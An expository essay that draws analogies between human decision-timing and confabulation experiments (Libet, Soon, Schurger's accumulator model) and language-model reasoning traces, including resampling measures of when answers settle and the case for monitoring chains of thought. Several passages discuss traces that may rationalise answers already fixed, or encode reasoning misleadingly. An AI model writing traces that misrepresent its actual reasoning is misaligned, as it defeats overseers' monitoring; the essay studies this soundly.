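# Decision-timing and confabulation experiments in humans as analogies for AI reasoning traces

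## Reasoning traces and what it means for an outcome to be settled

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer or action. It usually reads like an argument that splits a problem into steps, tries something, corrects a slip, and reaches a conclusion that seems to follow. Developers train current reasoning models to write long traces because the extra text improves the answers. Readers tend to take the trace as the explanation of the answer, but the reasons in it may not have produced the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the model thinks first and then decides, or decides first and then thinks.

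Three bodies of research on humans suggest that a reasoning trace might be an account written for an outcome that something else had already fixed. Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that starts before a person reports deciding to move. The best-known example is the readiness potential, a slow electrical drift measured at the scalp. Psychologists have documented people sincerely giving explanations for their behaviour that do not match its causes. In experiments on choice blindness, participants receive the option they did not choose, often fail to notice, and then give reasons for choosing it. How far the comparison holds depends on how a trace is produced and on what "already fixed" means.

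### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the sequence so far, passes it through a stack of layers that each turn one set of numbers into another, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity, or activations. A sampling procedure draws one token from the probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the next forward pass starts from the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

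$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". The procedure is the same for the trace and for the answer after it.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a room who is working on a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in, and in each interval they can read the board and add a single word. They might do several sums in their head before writing one result, or use abbreviations that only they understand. The board holds whatever they need to continue, which may be a poor record of how they reached that point.

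The picture leaves out the key-value cache. Models do not normally reprocess the whole text at every step. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains, they store two vectors, a key and a value, for each past token at every layer. The pass for a new token attends to these vectors, so it reads intermediate results of earlier passes as well as the words. Levy and colleagues reply that the model would recompute everything in the cache exactly from the same tokens. That is right as long as all the tokens are still there. When a system keeps only a moving window of recent text, the retained states may still carry information about words that have dropped out (*Thinking Outside the Box*, 2026). But even when all the tokens remain, the text is not the only channel. A partial result can sit in the activity at token 40, never appear in words, and feed the pass at token 90. Anyone with the model's weights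 could recompute that result from the tokens, but not by reading the English alone.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading traces on a limit of the cache. Cached information moves forward along the text and upward through the layers, never down. In a model with 40 layers, a result from layer 30 is available to later tokens only from layer 31 upward. Layer 5 can use it only if the model writes something down and the written token enters again at the bottom. A long enough chain of serial steps therefore has to pass through the text. The paper calls this the necessity of thinking out loud and contrasts it with a propensity to do so, where the model could manage without the trace but writes one anyway. The human analogy applies best in cases of propensity. Even when the trace is necessary, it may contain only some of the reasoning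 that mattered.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question, writes 400 tokens and answers B. Somebody who has studied its activity remarks that the answer "was already there" at token 50. That could mean any of the following:

- The outcome was decodable. An observer of the model's activity at token 50 could have predicted B better than chance.
- The model was leaning. B was more likely than any other answer, but some continuations from that point would have ended in A, C or D.
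- The outcome was settled. Nearly every continuation from that point would have ended in B.
- The written reasons had no effect. The answer would have been B whatever the trace had said.

Decodability is how well an observer can predict the outcome. Leaning and being settled describe how the possible outcomes are distributed, given a prefix (the prompt plus the part of the trace written so far). The claim about the reasons concerns what would have happened if the text had been different, so evidence for it has to come from changing or removing the text.

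### A definition by resampling

To make "settled" exact, stop the trace after $t$ tokens and have the model continue from that prefix many times, with fresh sampling each time. Let $p_t(a)$ be the share of those continuations that end in outcome $a$. Then $a$ is settled at $t$, to tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$p_s(a) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \ge t \text{ on the trace.}$$

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition with a threshold of 0.8, which is a tolerance of 0.2.

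In an invented example, a model has to say whether a 100-dollar coat is cheaper with 20 per cent off followed by a further 10 per cent off, or with 30 per cent off at once. From the bare prompt, 60 per cent of continuations end in the right answer (30 per cent at once), so $p_0 = 0.6$. The rest add the two discounts and see no difference. When the model writes that the coat costs 80 dollars after the first discount, $p_t$ rises to 0.75. When it writes that 10 per cent of 80 is 8, leaving 72, $p_t$ reaches 0.99 and stays there for another sixty tokens while the model checks the sum and phrases its reply. At a tolerance of 0.05, the right answer is more likely but not settled before the line with the 72, and settled from that line onward.

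What happened between 0.6 and 0.99 deserves some care. By construction, $p_t$ is the average of the values $p_{t+1}$ could take, weighted by the probability of each next token:

$$p_t(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prefix}) \; p_{t+1}(a \mid w).$$

So $p_t$ has no tendency to rise. Of a hundred traces that start from the coat prompt, about sixty will climb towards 1 and about forty will fall to 0. The prompt and the weights are the same in all hundred, so the different outcomes come from the sampled tokens. While $p_t$ is changing, what the model writes affects its final value.

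The same averaging explains why the definition requires $p$ to stay high. Once $p_t$ is at 0.99, the probability that it ever drops to 0.5 or below is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2 per cent, by a standard bound for quantities that average out in this way. At 0.8 the bound is 40 per cent, so such a drop could still be fairly likely.

Large reversals do occur. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) resampled completions at each token of answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, held a stable lead until the thirty-fourth token, when the distribution collapsed onto a different actress, Mia Sara. A prediction based on the leading answer at token 30 would have been wrong.

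The reliability of a measured $p_t$ depends on how the continuations are sampled and how many there are. They need the same random sampling as the original trace. If the model always takes its most probable token, every continuation from a point on the trace reproduces the rest of it, and the outcome looks settled from the prompt onward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, call that result a tautology of deterministic decoding. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew sixteen continuations at every sixteenth token. Even if all sixteen agree, the 95 per cent Wilson interval extends down to 0.81. Raising that lower bound to 0.99 would take about 380 unanimous continuations, so an experiment with limited compute has to accept a looser tolerance.

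With that tolerance, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured sixteen open-weight models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. The point at which the outcome settled varied more between individual traces of one model on one task than between models or tasks. Saying that a model "decides early" would hide most of that variation.

Forced answering cuts the trace short and measures the answer the model gives at once, whereas resampling lets the model continue from the same point and measures where it ends up. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separated the two measures by drawing eight new continuations from each of 24 prefixes at which the forced answer was correct.

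A settled answer can still be wrong. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), researchers cut traces partway through and regenerated the rest. The original answer came back more often when it was correct, but wrong answers can be stable too. Zhang and colleagues found eight traces in which the model's preference had stabilised on a wrong answer before the model gave it.

### Where the claims come apart

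Decodability is the weakest of the four claims and the easiest to overinterpret. If every prefix in a yes-or-no task gives one outcome a probability of 0.6, a perfect observer would be right 60 per cent of the time, which is better than chance, even though no outcome is settled at any prefix. Higher accuracy is still ambiguous. An observer could score 95 per cent because every prefix gives one outcome a probability of 0.95, or because nine in ten outcomes are completely settled and the rest are coin flips. Accuracy averaged over many prompts would be the same in both cases.

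Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate two explanations for why a model's activity predicts its later output. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because later tokens will need it. In "breadcrumbs", it computes what the next token needs, which happens to be useful later too. They compared ordinary models with models whose training gave each pass no incentive to prepare for later ones. In small language models such as GPT-2 the difference was slight, which favours breadcrumbs, but in the larger Pythia 2.8B pre-caching was no longer negligible. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs, for Google's Gemma 2 and predictions up to five tokens ahead. The task seems to matter a good deal. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that activity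 before output mostly concerned the next few tokens when models generated strings from a formal grammar, but reached further ahead when they had to find a path. So a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activity) may pick up either a plan or a by-product that merely correlates with the outcome.

The inference from "settled" to "the reasons had no effect" is even less sound, though the human analogy invites it. An outcome that is settled at token 200 may depend entirely on the first 200 tokens, as with the coat. Even an outcome settled from the bare prompt may depend on the trace. If a capable model is asked for 17 × 24 × 31, nearly every continuation will end in 12,648, so $p_0$ is close to 1. Yet the same model might fail if it had to answer at once. Each continuation contains the multiplication, and the outcome is settled because the model does the multiplication reliably.

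Text written after the settling point is more likely than earlier text to have no effect on the answer, but this also needs separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave a model sums with a yes-or-no verdict at the end of a five-line template. In the basic version, the verdict came around token 43, and the model's preference between the two answers had stabilised about 17 tokens earlier on average. They say explicitly that this does not prove the remaining text irrelevant or a rationalisation. *VERS* (2026) tests the question more directly. The researchers let a model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Starting from that same text each time, they then had the model return the answer, close its reasoning and write an answer, continue as usual, or continue under one of two interventions. Because every branch starts from the same text, a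 difference in accuracy between stopping and continuing measures the effect of the later reasoning.

Text can also affect the outcome without working as the reasons it appears to state. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs those numbers to compute the next, 42, but they hardly explain it. A different program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, subtract ten from each on reading, and compute the next term just as well, but its text would mislead anyone who took the figures at face value. Answering the opening question therefore requires establishing both whether the text affected the outcome and whether it did so through its stated content.

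### Reasons before, during and after an act

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, but the human experiments mostly don't examine reasons given before an act. In the experiments on the timing of movement, participants typically give no reasons; they move when they feel like it and then report when they first felt the urge. In the studies of mistaken explanations and choice blindness, people usually explain something they have already done or chosen.

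The definition of "settled" narrows the gap somewhat because it separates the point at which an outcome is settled from the point at which the model answers. If the outcome settles at token 200 and the model answers at token 400, the 200 tokens in between read like deliberation, but they are the part of the trace that most resembles a person explaining a choice already made. They still differ from a participant's explanation, which comes too late to change the choice it explains, because each token is an input to every later forward pass and could, with low probability, still change the outcome.

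Models that act in several steps, by searching the web or running code, also write text between steps, and the same paragraph may justify the last step and plan the next. When a user later asks a model why it chose B, the model generates a new reply from a prefix that already contains B. This exchange resembles the interviews in the human studies more closely than the trace does.

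## Libet's clock experiment and its successors

The debate about whether the brain decides before the person does grew out of an experiment with usable recordings from five students. In the 1960s, researchers had found that the negative drift of the readiness potential begins up to a second or more before a person moves voluntarily, which seems a long time to prepare a flick of the wrist. Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, wanted to know whether the feeling of wanting to move arises that early too. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared when the feeling arises with when the readiness potential begins.

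### The 1983 experiment

After some training, each participant attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart. They lay back in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light travel round a small screen like the second hand of a clock, but it completed the circle in 2.56 seconds, so one "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. They had to let the spot go round once and then, whenever they felt like it, abruptly bend the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions, the experimenters also told them to let the urge come by itself and not to plan when to move.

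Electrodes on the forearm picked up the start of muscle activity, which served as time zero. A few seconds later the participant reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues collected this time, called the W time, in two ways. In some sessions participants read the position off the dial. In others the spot jumped to a new place after each movement, and they said only whether their awareness had come before, at or after that position. Both methods gave similar values.

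The readiness potential is about ten times weaker than the noise around it, as Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, so it is hard to see in a recording of a single movement. Libet and colleagues lined up the recordings of 40 movements at time zero and averaged them, so activity unrelated to the movement tended to cancel out. Each series of 40 yielded one readiness potential and one mean W time. Two investigators judged by eye where the main negative shift began, and the team computed a second estimate of the onset from the area under the curve.

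In 25 of the 37 series, participants said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous. In 20 of those 25, the signal began an average of 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active (the usual round figure is 550). W time averaged 192 milliseconds before muscle activity, so the signal began 343 milliseconds before W time. In the other five, the main shift in the signal began only 270 milliseconds before the movement and 87 milliseconds before W time, although the area measure gave a gap of 334 milliseconds between the signal and W time. In the twelve series where participants remembered planning some of the movements, the signal began about a second before the movement and roughly 800 milliseconds before W time.

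In other series, participants used the same clock to time a faint, unpredictable pulse to the skin, which they placed on average 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting W time for this error moves it from about 200 to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap between the readiness potential and W time. Participants also timed the movement itself, and placed it 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. This is hard to explain if they were reporting feedback from the arm, and Libet and colleagues suggested that they might be sensing the outgoing command.

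### From two times to an unconscious start

If conscious will sets an act going, it should appear before the readiness potential or together with it. Libet (1999) later gave this as the prediction of the traditional view of the will. The 1983 argument against it has five steps:

1. The readiness potential reflects brain activity that leads to the movement.
2. That activity begins no later than the onset of the potential, and perhaps earlier in regions that the electrodes miss.
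3. W time is the moment at which the participant first becomes aware of intending to move.
4. The onset precedes W time by several hundred milliseconds.
5. So the brain starts the act before the person is aware of any intention, and the start is unconscious.

Libet and colleagues' original conclusion is more careful than its reputation. They wrote that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act" before any reportable awareness. A decision would settle the outcome, or nearly settle it, whereas preparation may only make a movement more likely. The averaged signal can't distinguish the two because it includes only recordings that end in a movement, leaving out cases in which similar activity began and then faded. Libet and colleagues considered a model in which random fluctuations must reach a threshold before the brain decides, and replied that something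 would still have to start the drift towards that threshold. Later work on accumulated noise challenges that reply.

Libet and colleagues also made two exceptions. First, a person might still consciously veto the act, since W time comes 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement. Participants said they had sometimes felt an urge, suppressed it and waited for another, but whether there is really time to cancel is a question for later experiments. Second, the evidence did not rule out conscious initiation and control of acts that follow deliberation about whether to act or what to do. This exception gets less attention than the veto, but it matters more for reasoning traces because, if they resemble anything in this literature, they resemble deliberation.

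### Choices seconds ahead, and single neurons

Libet's participants made the same movement every time, so the readiness potential could at most show that a movement was coming. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with two possible movements. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button and pressed it at once, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They took about 22 seconds on average to press, and in 89 per cent of cases they placed the decision within the last second before the press.

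The researchers trained a classifier on local patterns in the scans to predict which button the person would press. Participants pressed the two buttons about equally often, so chance was 50 per cent. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried predictive information seven seconds before the reported decision. Scanner signals lag behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds. A region further back, around the precuneus, was also predictive. The information was in the spatial pattern of activity in these regions, as their overall activity did not rise beforehand.

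*Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (Ota, 2020) reports that the early predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time. Schurger and colleagues call such accuracy only marginally better than a random guess. As with a model's outcomes, the average could mean that the brain leaned slightly towards one choice on every trial, or that the choice was already settled on one trial in five and the predictions were at chance on the rest. Neither case supports the idea that the brain had usually decided seven seconds ahead. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, quoted in Scientific American's *Unconscious Decisions*, nevertheless took the result to show that actions come from preconscious brain activity and not from conscious thinking. Soon's team was more cautious, saying in a press release on the German science news service idw that they did not yet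 know where the final decision is made, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these brain areas have prepared.

A control experiment makes it harder to call the early signal unconscious. When Soon and colleagues fixed the moment of choice, so that participants selected a button consciously, they found that activity in the frontopolar cortex also predicted the choice during the selection. They suggested that similar networks might prepare conscious and unconscious decisions.

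Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) measured brain activity much more finely, using electrodes that surgeons had implanted in twelve patients with epilepsy. They recorded about a thousand single neurons while the patients pressed a button at will and reported W time from a Libet-style clock. According to Ota's summary, neurons in the medial frontal cortex, where the readiness potential seems to arise, began to change their firing about a second before W time. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when patients could choose which hand to use, the rise in firing was larger on the side of the brain opposite the hand they moved. Using 256 neurons from one motor region, pooled across patients, a classifier could distinguish activity 700 milliseconds before W time from baseline activity with more than 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent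 by chance.

Fried's 80 per cent and Soon's 60 per cent measure accuracy on different tasks. Soon's classifier chose between left and right. Fried's distinguished activity in the run-up to a reported urge from activity in an earlier baseline, using data from trials that ended in a press. The higher figure therefore shows that the run-up is easy to recognise once we know that a press followed, but not how often such activity rises without leading to a press.

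### How far to trust W time

All of these studies depend on people reporting when they decided. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, pooled 43 studies with 804 participants. Only six of those studies, with 53 participants in total, measured the interval under debate, from the onset of brain activity to W time. It averaged 479 milliseconds (95 per cent confidence interval 344 to 614), and the predicted range for a new study of the same kind was 116 to 842 milliseconds. These results support Libet's finding that brain activity begins before W time, but they come from few participants. Braun and colleagues counted only one full replication of the original experiment. Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2018) published its data in *EEG data and introspective reports from the Libet׳s experiment replication*.

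Across a larger set of 33 studies, W time averaged 122 milliseconds before the movement, noticeably later than Libet's 200. It also shifts with details that should not matter. Braun and colleagues found that people who entered the time with a mouse or keyboard placed W 131 milliseconds before the movement, while people who said it aloud placed it 56 milliseconds before.

The order of the tasks may matter even more. In two series of studies that Braun and colleagues describe, participants who timed their movements before their intentions reproduced Libet's pattern, while those who began with their intentions placed both intention and movement about equally far ahead of the actual movement. Perhaps people learn what "the moment of wanting to move" means by contrast with the moment of moving. There was a hint of this order effect in the 1983 data, where W time came about 50 milliseconds earlier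 in sessions that had begun with timing the movement.

A defender of Libet can point out that only reporting W too late threatens his conclusion, because if people report it too early, the true gap is larger than the measured one. For a critic to be right, awareness must have begun several hundred milliseconds before people said it did, and shifts of 50 or 75 milliseconds are far too small.

In an experiment by Banks and Isham (2009), *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, participants pressed a button and heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later, which made the press seem to happen later than it had. The later the beep, the later participants said they had decided to press. The beep came after the press, so it can't have changed when anyone decided. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 milliseconds made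 the reported decision time 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely work out when they decided from when they seem to have acted.

The shifts are again small next to a gap of 350 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues had also anticipated the objection that awareness of the movement might make W later, and replied that their participants concentrated on the earliest urge they could notice. They could add that the skin-pulse series had already measured how badly people read the clock. But that series tests the timing of an external event, whose true time is known. If people mostly infer W from the movement, it is weak evidence of when the intention began. The small size of the shifts does not show that W is accurate, because the shifts do not measure the error in the original report. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) likewise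 argues from accumulating evidence that the apparent lateness of awareness is an artefact of the clock method.

The best remaining defence of Libet's conclusion relies on a different experiment. Soon and colleagues say their lead times are too long to be explained by errors in the reported moment of decision, and an error of seven seconds is indeed hard to believe. But at seven seconds, where the timing objection is weakest, the early signal is also least predictive of the choice, and predictions from it are right only about 60 per cent of the time.

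Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the Observer*, raised the more basic doubt that there may be no exact moment of awareness to report. The brain processes the spot's position and the urge to move in different places and over stretches of time, and there is no single place where both become conscious together. Events therefore need not seem to happen in the order the brain registered them. Libet accepted something similar for sensation. According to *Decoding time from space*, a review of clock-based timing, he held that a sensation takes about half a second to become conscious but that people experience it as happening at the time of the stimulus.

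Libet and colleagues also admitted that awareness might begin early and leave no memory, a possibility they could neither exclude nor test. Dennett and Kinsbourne go further and deny that, over such short intervals, any fact distinguishes being aware and then forgetting from never being aware. A defender of Libet's argument can answer that it doesn't need an exact moment of awareness, because awareness could be spread over a few hundred milliseconds and still begin after the brain activity. That answer works for a gap of 800 milliseconds and very well for one of seven seconds, but the gap for spontaneous movements was only 343 milliseconds, and the onset of awareness could be spread over an interval that long.

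### Urge, intention and decision

In *Effective Intentions* (2009), the philosopher Alfred Mele asks what W time marks, assuming it is accurate. An urge is a pull towards doing something, and people often have urges they never act on. To intend to do something is to have made up one's mind to do it. A decision, for Mele, is the momentary act of forming an intention. Someone on a diet who walks past a bakery may feel the urge to buy a cake well before deciding to buy one, or without ever deciding to.

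In the 1983 experiment, Libet and colleagues' instructions did not distinguish between "wanting" to move and having an "urge", "intention" or "decision" to move, and participants mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". On Mele's reading, the early part of the readiness potential could belong to a process that produces an urge, while the intention forms much later, perhaps around W time. Reaction times give him some support. People who wait for a signal and then move as fast as they can take roughly 230 milliseconds. If an intention to move *now* takes about that long to reach the muscles, it forms closer to 200 milliseconds before the movement than to 550.

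There is weak evidence that the wording matters. In the data that Braun and colleagues pooled, people who reported their urge placed it 160 milliseconds before the movement, while those who reported their intention placed it 98 milliseconds before. The difference is consistent with Mele's view but was not statistically significant.

A defender might say that the distinction between an urge and a decision matters little in this task, because participants have no reason not to bend their wrists, so the urge nearly amounts to the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the participants who felt urges and suppressed them. A defender might also say that even if the early activity produces only an urge, the first step towards the act is still unconscious, which is all that "prepare to initiate" claims. I think this saves the weaker wording, but it gives up the claim that the brain had already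 decided.

Ota records a related objection, that having an intention and noticing it are different mental states and that W time marks only when the person notices the intention, so the intention might have been there from the start of the readiness potential. The defender has a good answer, which is that an intention the person has not yet noticed is hardly the *conscious* intention that was supposed to start the act.

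### The form of the argument

What outlived the details of the clock is an argument in three steps:

1. An early signal predicts the act.
2. Awareness of deciding comes later.
3. So awareness did not cause the act.

Mele's distinction counts against step 1 as it is usually understood, with "predicts" taken to mean "is the decision". So do the low accuracy in Soon's study and the proposal that the readiness potential is largely accumulated noise. If the readiness potential causes awareness, the two should come early or late together, but *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that Haggard and Eimer (1999) found the potential tended to come later on trials with early awareness. The lateralised readiness potential, which reflects preparation of one particular hand, did vary with awareness in the expected way, so a defender of step 1 can rely on that signal instead. However, Braun and colleagues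 cite an experiment by Trevena and Miller (2002) in which the conscious intention came before the lateralised potential.

The beep experiment, the effects of task order, the doubts about an exact moment, and the gap between having an intention and noticing it are all reasons to doubt step 2.

Step 3 would be open to attack even if the first two were beyond dispute. Early brain activity might produce the act by way of a conscious intention. Ota calls this the causal nexus objection. Similarly, when the first domino in a row falls, we can predict that the tenth will fall, but the fifth still knocks over the sixth. The defender can answer that a conscious intention with unconscious causes does not *initiate* anything. That may be true, but then the conclusion is about where the causal sequence begins, and awareness can still be one of the causes within it.

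The argument also omits an earlier conscious state. Participants agree at the start of the session to move when they feel an urge, and *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) argues that such conditional intentions configure the later decision process. If so, awareness helped to cause the act before the signal began, which is another objection to step 3. The defender then has to narrow the claim to the choice of when to move, the part of the act that participants had least reason to care about.

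The same three steps lead to the claim that a model decided before it deliberated, if a probe takes the place of the electrode and written reasons take the place of awareness. Step 3 has the same gap in this version, but researchers can test it by changing the text, whereas Libet could not remove a participant's awareness to see whether the wrist still moved.

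## The readiness potential as accumulated noise

Libet's argument depends on the readiness potential being a sign of a decision, or at least of preparation. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) presents a working model of the alternative that Libet and colleagues had set aside, in which random fluctuations carry activity to a threshold. In the model, the decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. The slow rise before the decision consists largely of fluctuations that happened to go up, and it appears in the average because researchers average only the recordings in which this happened.

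### The accumulator

Psychologists have long used accumulator models to explain judgements about what people see. Someone trying to tell whether a distant bus is the number 3 or the number 8 gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and then answers. Libet's participants had no such evidence, because the instructions were to move spontaneously and for no particular reason. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism anyway and feeds it with its own noise:

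$$dx = (I - kx)\,dt + c\,\xi\,\sqrt{dt}$$

Here $x$ is the level of activity that favours moving, and $dx$ is its change over a short time step $dt$. $I$ is a constant push towards moving, called urgency in the paper, and is included because participants know they have to move at some point in every trial. The leak, $kx$, drains activity faster the higher $x$ is. In the last term, $\xi$ is a fresh random number at each step and $c$ sets the strength of the noise. The square root is there because independent random steps partly cancel, so in four times as long they typically move $x$ only twice as far.

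The fitted values were $I = 0.11$, $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.298, with $c$ fixed at 0.1 and time measured in seconds. If $x$ starts at zero and there is no noise, the push adds 0.11 per second at first, but the leak grows with $x$ until the two balance at $I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22$. After two seconds $x$ is at 0.14, after four it is at 0.19, and after ten it has practically levelled off. Since 0.22 is below the threshold, a participant with no noise would never move.

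With noise, $x$ wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{2k} = 0.1$. The threshold is only 0.078 higher, so a modest upward fluctuation is enough to cross it. At the threshold, the leak exceeds the push by 0.039 per second, so only noise can carry $x$ across. The push makes a movement likely before long by keeping $x$ near the threshold, but the timing depends on the noise.

This also answers Libet's objection that something must start the drift towards the threshold. The push is there from the beginning of the trial because the participant has agreed to move, and nothing further has to happen to start the final climb. A higher $x$ does make movement soon more likely. With the fitted values, about 40 per cent of continuations from 0.22 cross the threshold within the next second, compared with about two thirds from 0.26. But the moment of movement is not settled until the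 crossing, and even then the model leaves room for a last-moment cancellation.

### How averaging makes a ramp

Imagine an endless recording of $x$ with no threshold and no movements. We pick out every moment at which $x$ is at 0.298, line up the recordings at those moments and average them. The average at the chosen moment is 0.298, because that is how we chose it. The average $s$ seconds earlier is

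$$0.22 + 0.078\,e^{-0.5s},$$

which gives 0.267 one second before, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.231 four seconds before. The result is a smooth ramp that steepens towards the end, even though the individual recordings are jagged and may have been falling a second earlier. It arises because $x$ changes slowly. If it is high now, it was probably somewhat high a second ago. Statisticians call this property autocorrelation.

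The same formula gives the average $s$ seconds after the chosen moment, so the curve falls as smoothly as it rose. The rise is no more evidence of preparation than the fall is, but we tend to read it as preparation because in the experiment a movement follows it.

Unlike this simplified case, the model of the experiment starts each trial at zero and aligns the trials to the *first* crossing. This alignment makes the final rise steeper, because every path must have stayed below the threshold until then. The explanation for the ramp is the same, and it also casts doubt on Libet's onset of about 550 milliseconds. As Schurger and colleagues point out in their 2021 review, a curve of this shape flattens out gradually into the past, so there is no principled way to choose where it begins. If the onset is not an event in any single trial, it makes little sense to ask whether it came before W time.

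To test the model, the 2012 team had participants do 50 trials of Libet's task. They chose the push, leak and threshold that best reproduced how long people waited before moving, then used those values unchanged to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The average simulated path, turned upside down because the potential is negative, accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the measured curve from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the button press. They left out the last 150 milliseconds of the curve, which they attribute to carrying out the movement.

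Fitting the waiting times first makes the model's match to the readiness potential more convincing than a curve fitted directly to the brain data would be. Nearby parameter values also matched the potential less well. But many processes, including real preparation, produce a smooth rise. A good fit shows that accumulated noise *could* produce the readiness potential, which is roughly what the paper claims.

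### Interrupting people who are not about to move

The more distinctive prediction is that fast responses to an unpredictable signal to move should follow a slow negative drift that began well before the signal. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, even when no movement is coming, the signal should sometimes arrive when activity is already close to the threshold, and the response should then be fast.

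Schurger and colleagues tested this in 13 people with a version of the task called Libetus interruptus. Participants again pressed a button whenever they felt like it, but in some of the 150 trials a click came at a random time before they had pressed, and they had to press as fast as they could. The researchers compared the fastest third of each person's responses to the click with the slowest third. Over the half second before the click, the potential was significantly more negative in the fast trials than in the slow ones (P < 0.005).

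Preparation for the click can't explain this, since nobody could know when it would come. Participants might have been about to move anyway when they heard a click, so the researchers had asked them to say "coincidence" whenever this happened, and excluded those trials, which made up 4 per cent on average. People might also have grown readier to move late in a trial, but fast and slow responses were spread similarly over the trial, so this doesn't explain the fast ones.

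One objection is that the brain may often begin to prepare a movement unconsciously and then stop. The paper replies that this is the same as its own proposal, since it uses "fluctuation" to mean preparation that comes and goes without a movement. I think the reply is right as far as Libet's conclusion is concerned, because such preparation would not settle whether the person moves.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about what is fluctuating. Responses of intermediate speed followed a potential almost as negative as the one before fast responses, so much of the contrast may come from the slow trials. Lapses of attention could produce the same pattern if they slow people down and make the potential less negative. Such lapses would still be fluctuations rather than decisions, but they need not involve activity accumulating towards a movement. According to the paper, the results do not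 prove that the readiness potential reflects spontaneous activity.

### Classifying and predicting

The same problem affects attempts to predict *which* choice a person will make. *Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary walker in a narrow room. At each step, the walker goes left or right with equal probability. Each end wall has a button that the walker presses on every visit, but the button turns on its light only if the power is on. The power comes on rarely and at random. The walker has time to cross the room many times between two such occasions, so its position at an ordinary moment gives no information about which light will come on next.

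Rusconi and Valleriani then copied the procedure of the brain-scanning studies. They collected many stretches of walking that ended in a left or a right light, aligned them at the moment of the light, and trained a standard classifier to predict which light it would be from the walker's position at each earlier step. Its accuracy was above 50 per cent several steps before the light and rose to 100 per cent at the light. Anyone who did not know how the data were generated would have concluded that the walker's choice was predictable in advance.

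The mistake is easier to see in a simpler version of the room, where the power is always on. When the walker is one step from the left wall, the left light has a 50 per cent chance of coming on at the next step. If we already know that some light will come on at that step, the chance is 100 per cent, because only the left wall is within reach. Aligning the recordings to the outcome gives the classifier this extra information, which a forecaster watching the walker in real time does not have.

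The more slowly a signal changes, the earlier it appears to predict the choice. In a larger room the walker takes longer to get away from a wall, so accuracy rises earlier. If the walker can jump from any position to any other in one step, accuracy stays at 50 per cent until the light. Large, slow brain networks could therefore look more predictive than small, fast ones without holding any more information about the choice.

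Soon and colleagues also aligned their scans to the participants' decisions. The random-walk simulation does not prove that their 60 per cent accuracy arose the same way, because that would require brain patterns that drift slowly enough to matter seven seconds later, and the simulation can't show whether they do. But it does mean that a classifier's above-chance accuracy is not enough to show that the choice was predictable at that time. The same caution applies to language models. A probe that reads a model's activity at a fixed point after the prompt uses only what is available then, but one that reads it 50 tokens before the final answer relies on knowing where the answer will come.

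### What a false-alarm rate would add

Averages aligned to movements show how often a movement had a ramp before it. To predict movements from ramps, we also need to count the ramps that no movement follows.

In an invented example, a person moves once every ten seconds, and a detector for the ramp goes off in 80 per cent of the one-second windows just before a movement and 10 per cent of all other windows. Over 100 movements, it goes off in 80 of the 100 windows before a movement and 90 of the 900 others, so fewer than half of its alarms precede a movement. If the ramp showed that the brain had already decided to move, false alarms should be rare, apart from detector errors and cancelled movements, but if it is a passing fluctuation, they should be common.

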